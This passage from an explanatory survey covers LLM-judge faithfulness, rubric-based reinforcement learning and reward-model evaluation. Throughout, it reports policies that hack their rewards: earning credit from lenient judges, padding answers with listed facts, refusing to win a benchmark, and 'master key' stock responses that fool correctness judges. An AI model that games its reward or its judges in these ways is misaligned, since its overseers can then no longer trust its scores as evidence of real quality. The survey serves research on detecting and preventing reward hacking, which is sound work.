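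In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that the expert preferred. o3's reasons included that the other answer was too long and didn't name the game. o3-mini's reasons included the chosen answer's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", but o3-mini never checked the length. Overall, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini found almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons.

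Rewarding a Qwen3 judge only for correct verdicts made its reasons worse. The share of the experts' reasons that it found fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a measure of how well the judge's reasons matched the experts'. The share of the experts' reasons it found rose to 37%, and one-sided praise nearly disappeared. On creative writing, which different people had annotated, the share found rose by only about one point. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

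Policies trained against the judge rewarded for both also scored higher on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, at 69% compared with 62%. But the refusing policy did so well on this benchmark that the higher score is weak evidence of better writing.

Human explanations are scarce, so Li and colleagues trained a helper model on 12,000 critiques to list the points a good critique should cover. The helper then graded the judge's critiques on 48,000 more pairs that had only a verdict. The resulting judges beat those trained on verdicts alone across seven benchmarks. But *R-Align* (2026) trained judges to match reference explanations, and its 14-billion-parameter judge still gave an inadequate explanation for 15% to 29% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark.

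A judge's reasons can match an expert's without having produced its verdict. Researchers can test for this by changing something irrelevant and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare two paraphrases of the same summary, with labels attributing one to a language model and the other to an older program. The researchers swapped the labels and then corrected them. Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, and judges told to reason through four criteria did so in 76% to 82%. The explanations changed substantially even when the verdict stayed the same.

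A stricter procedure helped. The judge first writes notes supported by quotations, then scores the summaries from those notes alone. Under this procedure, verdicts changed in 5% to 22% of cases. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the judges favoured the padding in their explanations 15% to 26% of the time, compared with 30% to 55% when they gave a brief explanation and 48% to 70% when they reasoned by criteria. Asking for structured reasons had made the judges favour padding more often than asking for a brief explanation. The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

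Research on language models in general suggests that a model can reach a decision before it writes its reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a simple probe can predict a model's final answer from its internal state before it writes any reasoning. Pushing that state towards a wrong answer changed the model's conclusion, and the model sometimes invented premises to support the new one. The written reasoning may still carry the decision through to the verdict. In the judges that *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined, the word giving the verdict merely copied the conclusion already reached in the preceding text.

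How much a judge checks for itself varies with the judge and the situation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sorted judges' reasoning into independent verification, shortcuts and rationalisation. Judges from the Qwen3.5 family used independent verification in essentially every correct verdict. But gpt-oss did so mainly when it could not rely on agreement between the debaters, and otherwise took shortcuts, even when its verdict was correct.

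### Order, familiar style and empty answers

The order of the answers can also change a verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open models by reading the verdict directly from their output probabilities, without written reasoning. Averaging over both orders raised accuracy from 69.0% to 81.5% on a set of easy pairs, and from 57.7% to 62.5% across eight benchmarks. Averaging doubles the computation and removes only the effect of order. On LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, it lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, because the order effect had partly hidden a preference for longer answers.

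The models nevertheless contained some of the information needed for a better verdict. A small classifier trained on their internal states and human labels scored 84.6% on LLMBar, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. This doesn't show that the judges used the information, but a wrong verdict may leave out some of what the network represents.

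Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. Tapwal and colleagues cite earlier work that found this preference, but it was hard to isolate in their own first experiments. Their judges preferred summaries by language models to those by older programs, often because the language models' summaries were better. The risk matters most when the same model writes and grades the answers, as in DeepSeek-V4.

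Some judges even accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that decide whether a solution is correct, and found that many wrongly accepted certain stock responses, which it calls "master keys". A policy that discovers such a response can earn rewards without solving anything. The paper also presents new judges, called Master-RMs, trained to resist these responses without losing general accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter version judged 95.2% and 86.8% of answers correctly on two public benchmarks, better than GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. This training protects against known kinds of responses, but a policy can learn to exploit others, as the refusing policy did.

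### Who reads the reasons?

Each Meta training run lasted up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 answers per step, so the judge wrote more than a million assessments in a full-length run. At one a minute, reading them would take about 20,000 hours. Developers can read only a sample, which is likely to include common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault appears in 1% of assessments, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. If it appears in one of every 10,000, the chance is only 3%, and training may make the fault common before anyone looks again.

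Readable reasons therefore let people audit a reward, but they don't make it transparent. An audit can find a judge that praises emoji or accepts an invented rule. It will miss a preference the judge never mentions, such as one for whichever answer comes first, unless someone changes the order and compares the verdicts. The refusals were discovered from the policy's answers, not from the judge's reasons.

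Developers may also drop the written reasons to reduce computing costs. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to replace roughly 660 written tokens of reasoning with about 75 internal steps, each a blend of many tokens that nobody can read. It averaged 69.0% across eight benchmark domains, compared with 68.1% for a judge that wrote its reasons, and ran six to seven times faster. The extra computation evidently doesn't have to be readable text.

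A separate model can turn the internal steps back into prose. In tests, it recovered the verdicts on every individual criterion for 94% of examples. But those tests used steps derived from existing written assessments, not steps the judge produced itself, so the prose may describe the judge's own reasoning less accurately.

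## Are written rubrics harder to game?

A judge that writes its own reasons has to decide both what matters in an answer and whether the answer has it, and it can get either wrong. A rubric settles what matters in advance by listing what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain or avoid, so the judge only has to check each item. These narrower questions should give a policy fewer ways to mislead the judge, and a small judge may be able to answer them.

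### From criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis needs in the first four hours. The rubric requires the answer to apply the standard formula and recommend a dose of about 150 milliequivalents. It gives slightly less weight to explaining why doctors correct only part of the acidosis at first. One criterion describes the pitfall of recommending the full calculated dose without mentioning the risks of correcting the acidosis too fast.

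A judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. Desirable properties have positive weights and faults have negative ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

reward = (weights of the desirable criteria met + sizes of the weights of the faults avoided) / (sizes of all the weights added up).

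Suppose a rubric has two criteria weighted 5 and 3 and a fault weighted −2. An answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault earns (5 + 0 + 2)/(5 + 3 + 2), or 7/10. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) instead subtract the weight of each fault committed and divide by the positive weights alone, which gives 5/8.

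The choice between these formulas makes no difference to GRPO, which divides each answer's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes three more answers to the same prompt, and they earn 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 under Mahmoud's formula. The four rewards average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The original answer is 0.34 standard deviations above average, so training makes it somewhat more likely. The best answer is 1.37 standard deviations above. The other formula stretches and shifts all four rewards but doesn't change these distances. A criterion that all four answers meet, or all four miss, has no effect on training.

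### The case for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a policy trained on the judge's direct score from 1 to 10, the best rubric-trained policy achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. But its reward was a single score from 1 to 10 that the judge gave after reading the whole rubric, rather than a weighted sum over the criteria, so nobody could see how much each criterion had counted.

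Some of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other prompts from it:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's direct score | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
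| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric added 8.1 points when no reference answer was available and 4.2 points when one was. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of these gains may come from answers that GPT-4o-mini in particular overrates. This is less of a concern for the GPQA result because GPQA questions have fixed answers.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used rubrics for everyday requests. They collected 130,000 instructions from real conversations, had small models write answers of varying quality to each, and asked a larger model to list the ways an answer could fail. The larger model then scored new answers from 0 to 100 on each item. When a program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, the researchers averaged the program's result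 with the model's score. They used weighted averages of the item scores to choose the better answer in each pair, then trained on the pairs with DPO.

The table compares the resulting policy with policies trained the same way on choices made by two ordinary reward models. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers satisfy detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates on general requests.

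| Source of the choices | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork 27B | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The paper's title is too strong. Checklists did best where instructions contain explicit constraints, which are easy to turn into checklist items, but Skywork did better on general requests and much better on AlpacaEval. Checklists were the only source of feedback that improved scores on every benchmark, but they were worse than both reward models at predicting the preferences in RewardBench, especially on safety (71.4% compared with 93.0% for Skywork).

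Even this mild form of training produced some reward hacking. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone. DPO trained only on answers sampled beforehand, so the policy had little opportunity to find further exploits.

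### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains against rubrics for longer and can adapt to the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for five passes through about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used as rewards. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both.

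Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they identify the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous check. The rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject. For example, if the newly credited criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three members reject only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. The measure is conservative because a criterion does not count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

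| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the policy's gains came from credit it had not earned. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge. Their unearned share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

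The answers also got worse on HealthBench, so the rising rate probably doesn't just mean that real improvements were running out while errors continued as before. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, and GPT-4o-mini was four to six points behind. The experts' grades therefore support the ranking of the two training judges, but the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credit that gpt-oss-120b gave.

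Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the explanations into three kinds of error. The bicarbonate question can illustrate all of them:

| Error | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a reason, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer says to proceed carefully, and the judge infers a partial correction |
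| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer discusses bicarbonate dosing in general, and the judge accepts it as the specific recommendation |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. In 32.9% of the errors, the judge gave credit for a two-part requirement when the response met only one part. Splitting such criteria in two might prevent up to a third of the errors, though the researchers did not test this.

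### Knowing when to stop

Grading every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and measured the probability the policy assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The self-internalisation gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. A gap closer to zero means the policy now tends to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

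In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The weak training judge's score did not show when to stop, because it was still at or near its highest point when training ended. Across the three policy sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's reward, while stopping where the training judge's score peaked lost between 0.45 and 1.81.

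The measure works because answers written with the rubric in view remain a good standard throughout training. On medical prompts, the panel scored the untrained policy at 0.75 when that policy could see the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

Another way to study when exploitation begins is to plant known biases in a judge, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They can then see the true and biased rewards diverge and identify when the policy starts exploiting the bias. Researchers could use this test environment to check whether warning signs such as the self-internalisation gap appear early enough to be useful.

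### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the one trained on medical prompts under the strong judge. When the panel members graded by the rubric, they favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they graded without it, they favoured the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what changed:

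| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This did not show up in the self-internalisation gap, which was still narrowing at the end of the run, as expected of a measure that compares the policy with the rubric's criteria.

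The difference is probably larger because the panel, when grading without a rubric, was instructed to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No doctors compared the answers. On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 here. Still, all three panel members rated the trained model lower overall, and graders without a rubric also preferred the original model in the other three runs. The strong judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four fifths in science.

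Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem is an imbalance in the rubrics. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that reward it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Yes-or-no grading adds to the imbalance, because an answer that has already failed a criterion forbidding false statements loses no more credit under that criterion for making further ones, but still earns credit for each additional listed fact it includes.

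The trained model's behavior is consistent with this explanation. It met more of the criteria that reward including something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the share of safety disclaimers it supplied rose from 26% to 60%. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more of the inclusion criteria also wrote longer answers with more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria were met, so the number of false claims seems to have risen because the answers made more claims overall.

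All of this evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not rebalance the rubrics and train again. They also ran each setting only once. Experiments by Gunjal and colleagues suggest that rebalancing may not be simple. Removing every pitfall criterion from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They think models may be poor at writing such criteria, because this requires predicting the mistakes a policy will make.

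### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the criteria as they are but change which ones count. At each training step, they ignore a random 30% or 50% of each prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three. They score all 16 answers to the prompt with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them.

With dropout, every criterion still counts equally often over many steps, so the average direction of training hardly changes. But a lead that rests on one criterion becomes less dependable than a lead that rests on several. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, an answer that leads the others on only one criterion loses that lead half the time, while an answer that leads on four loses its whole lead only one time in 16. Dropout should therefore slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, such as opening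 every answer with a tidy summary to count as well organised. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the gold score, on prompts and criteria that were not in the training data. These are the results for the eight-billion-parameter model:

| Subject and rubric | Highest gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
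|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, 50% ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, 50% ignored | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a policy ten points better than the late average with dropout. Much like the reward transformations described earlier, dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot tell when the peak has passed.

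The gains in medicine are also uncertain. The largest was 3.0 points, for the four-billion-parameter model, which averaged 26.2% with half the criteria ignored and 23.2% with the full rubric. But a second run with the same setting averaged 23.1%. Nearly every other result comes from a single run, so differences of two or three points could be chance, though the seven-point gain in science is less likely to be.

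Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, and a trick keeps earning credit if any copy remains. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, two copies are both ignored only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and ignored whole groups. This raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size, although the largest gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two runs just described. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did slightly worse than leaving the weights unchanged.

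### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout cannot add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, has a language model write a bad answer that still satisfies the whole rubric. Asked for the capital of France, for example, the model might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. If the judge gives the answer full marks and a separate quality check confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

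The revised rubrics picked the better answer in 77.1% of pairs on average across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the improvement came more from better criteria than from additional ones.

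The researchers then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 requests with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that corrects for length or style. The researchers rightly call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because it compares finished policies and does not show whether quality would still decline in a longer run. In the main experiments, one language model served as the attacker, quality checker, repairer and reviewer, so a defect that it cannot recognise would remain after every round, and a policy might still exploit it.

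### Rewriting the rubric during training

Some exploits appear only during training. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies began to praise their own answers, for example by saying that the advice that followed was the most relevant, and judges accepted these claims. Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training. For each prompt, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. The remaining new criteria, about eight, count towards the reward in that step's update.

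One of their examples is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives marks only for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers can both earn full marks even though one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and the other adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing them shows that the rubric should also penalise irrelevant facts and reward useful detail.

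Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof supports adding those missing criteria, but does not show that a language model will find them. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their method, OnlineRubrics, improved results by up to 8% over fixed human-written rubrics. They instruct the model that writes new criteria to give them all positive weights, so the method penalises a fault only if that model writes a criterion that rewards avoiding it. Whether OnlineRubrics corrects the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found is untested.

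Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, also list DR Tulu, a research agent trained with GRPO on evolving rubrics. They warn that when the criteria and the policy change together, each can reinforce the other's errors, and the criteria can drift from their original purpose. For example, if the model that proposes criteria favors long answers, it could keep adding criteria that reward length as the policy's answers grow.

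Changing the rubric also makes the reward harder to inspect. OnlineRubrics generates eight new criteria for each of 1,864 expert prompts on each of three passes through the data. That makes about 45,000 criteria in a run, far more than anyone is likely to read. Rewards from different stages of training are also no longer comparable, because a stricter rubric can lower the reward even if the policy hasn't got worse. Rezaei and colleagues therefore measured progress on separate prompts whose human-written rubrics never changed.

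## How can a reward be tested before it is used?

The most reliable way to test a reward model is to train a policy against it, but this takes a lot of compute, so developers usually test the reward model alone, on pairs of answers held back from its training. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used public benchmark for reward models, contains such pairs for chat, reasoning and safety.

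Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the result of reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a policy can write three answers to a prompt, and two reward models, P and Q, both rank them correctly. The table shows the best policy under each reward model at β = 0.5.

| Answer | Reference policy | P's score | Policy trained on P | Q's score | Policy trained on Q |
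|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 0.0 | 8% | 0.0 | 2% |
| Fair | 40% | 0.2 | 9% | 1.8 | 71% |
| Excellent | 10% | 2.0 | 83% | 2.0 | 27% |

P and Q both have an accuracy of 100%, and their scores cover the same range. But a policy trained on P usually writes the excellent answer, while one trained on Q usually writes the fair answer. Best-of-N would pick the same answers with either, because it uses only the order of the scores.

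### Harder benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by giving the reward model four answers to choose from, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so they are less likely to be in a reward model's training data. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

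The "ties" area is the only one where the size of the gaps between scores matters. Its questions have several equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" when the user asks for a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that outputs a single number, has the highest score that Malik and colleagues report, 84.1. It scores 98.4 on staying on topic but only 66.3 on following precise instructions. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for known biases, including this one, which still led the public leaderboard at the time. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it came with an admission of doubt. A reward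 model can therefore lead a benchmark and still have a bias that a policy could exploit.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents RewardHackBench, a benchmark that tests for such biases directly. He and colleagues used it to check their retrained reward models. Its 1,203 pairs cover 13 kinds of flaw, including invented authorities, missing steps in an argument, and polished answers to a slightly different question. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw. The flawed versions have almost the same average length as the originals, so a reward model cannot succeed simply by favouring shorter or longer answers.

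Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, but most were much weaker in at least one area. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, for example, scored 74% overall but only 21% when the flaw was a missing caveat. That is below the 50% expected by chance, so a policy trained against this model would probably learn to drop caveats. However, the benchmark covers only flaws that its makers thought of, and they did not train policies to see whether its scores predict reward hacking.

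### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then optimised a policy against each. They treated each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies. They measured a proxy's success as the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. If these gains are 1.5 and 2.0, for example, the proxy delivers 75% of the possible improvement.

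The rank correlation between accuracy and success was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. These reward models differed mainly in the number of wrong labels, so their results were probably easier to predict than those of reward models with different base models and training data.

Malik and colleagues tested more varied reward models. They had 113 of them pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard benchmarks, and the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the results was 0.87. The scores were much less predictive of results from reinforcement learning. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies of similar quality.

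Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly in these runs because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe and apply it to their own base model. One drawback is that a reward model and a policy with the same base may share the values that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining. The PPO results came from tests of skills such as maths and coding, and such tests would not reveal shared values.

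Only one of these studies, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), used people to grade the trained policies. The researchers had nine popular reward models each pick better and worse answers to 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices with DPO, then collected 12,190 blind votes on Chatbot Arena. Five of the nine policies were rated higher than the original model, and the other four were rated slightly lower, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

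Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with these ratings. Accuracy at predicting Chatbot Arena votes correlated best with them, especially accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories, where the correlation peaked at 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. If so, GRM-Llama's 21% is more worrying than its average suggests. But with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. Chatbot Arena voters also supplied the test pairs and the final ratings, so some of the correlation may reflect their shared taste for certain styles.

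Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a weaker relationship. They used 13 reward models to train four small policies by reinforcement learning, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in gold reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

Accuracy can also mislead when the reward model is a judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. But when the judges were used to train a policy by choosing between pairs of its new stories, those that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge used to compare the policies also answered immediately and had the same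 kind of training as these judges, so it may share some of their errors. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

A stricter measure than accuracy may work better for judges. In *R-Align*, the accuracy of judges' verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies they trained, compared with 0.95 for a score that also takes the judges' reasons into account. However, the judges' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find.

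### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Reinforcement learning compares each answer's score with the average for the policy's own answers, so the policy learns little when its answers all get nearly the same score, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a policy's answers to a prompt receive. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the average variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

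The researchers tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against seven rewards, all adjusted to the same overall scale. ArmoRM was the gold reward. It also labelled the training data for five reward models, which used different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other models. The sixth reward kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the gaps between its scores, and the seventh was ArmoRM itself. The table shows four of the seven rewards.

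| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The version of ArmoRM with smaller gaps raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the version of ArmoRM whose gaps the researchers had deliberately shrunk. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation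 of 0.94.

High reward variance helps most early in training. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a proxy than when it was trained on ArmoRM, and with a proxy it sometimes fell. A reward model can also have high variance because it gives responses widely different scores but ranks them wrongly.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model separates good proofs from brilliant ones but gives every flawed proof about the same score. A policy that already writes good proofs can learn from it, but one that writes only flawed proofs will learn almost nothing. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models, the reward model that gave the largest gain in gold reward differed between policies. This also happened with GRPO, which rescales each group's scores and so might be expected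 to make up for small gaps.

Shang and colleagues show that some reward model errors can speed up learning. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. In their simplest model, each answer gets a push equal to its probability times its reward minus the average, or 0.01 × 1.44 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24 for the mediocre one. The push towards the mediocre answer is about 26 times as large, so the policy moves towards it. The policy can then stay there for a long time, because nearly all its answers get the same reward. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this delay.

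Partial credit can cause the same problem. Shang and colleagues trained a small model on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other and each earned half marks, the model could learn only the easier one. It could learn both when only answers that met both were rewarded. Many rubrics also give partial credit, so a rubric that grades each answer accurately may still train a weak policy poorly.

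Because of these results, Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to reinforce that answer. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better, but its correlation with that gain also stayed below 0.4.

### A practical sequence of tests

No single score reliably predicts the outcome of training, so developers can start with tests that need few resources and run the more demanding ones only on the reward models that pass.

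**Fixed pairs** of answers are better for rejecting bad reward models than for choosing among decent ones, as Malik's PPO runs show. Frick's results are a reason to check the weakest categories as well as the average. The pairs should also include good answers that are close in quality, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy at telling high-ranking answers from middling ones best predicted PPO results. This is probably because PPO moves the policy towards high-ranking answers. At this stage, developers can also measure reward variance without human labels by having the reward model score several of the policy's own answers to each training prompt.

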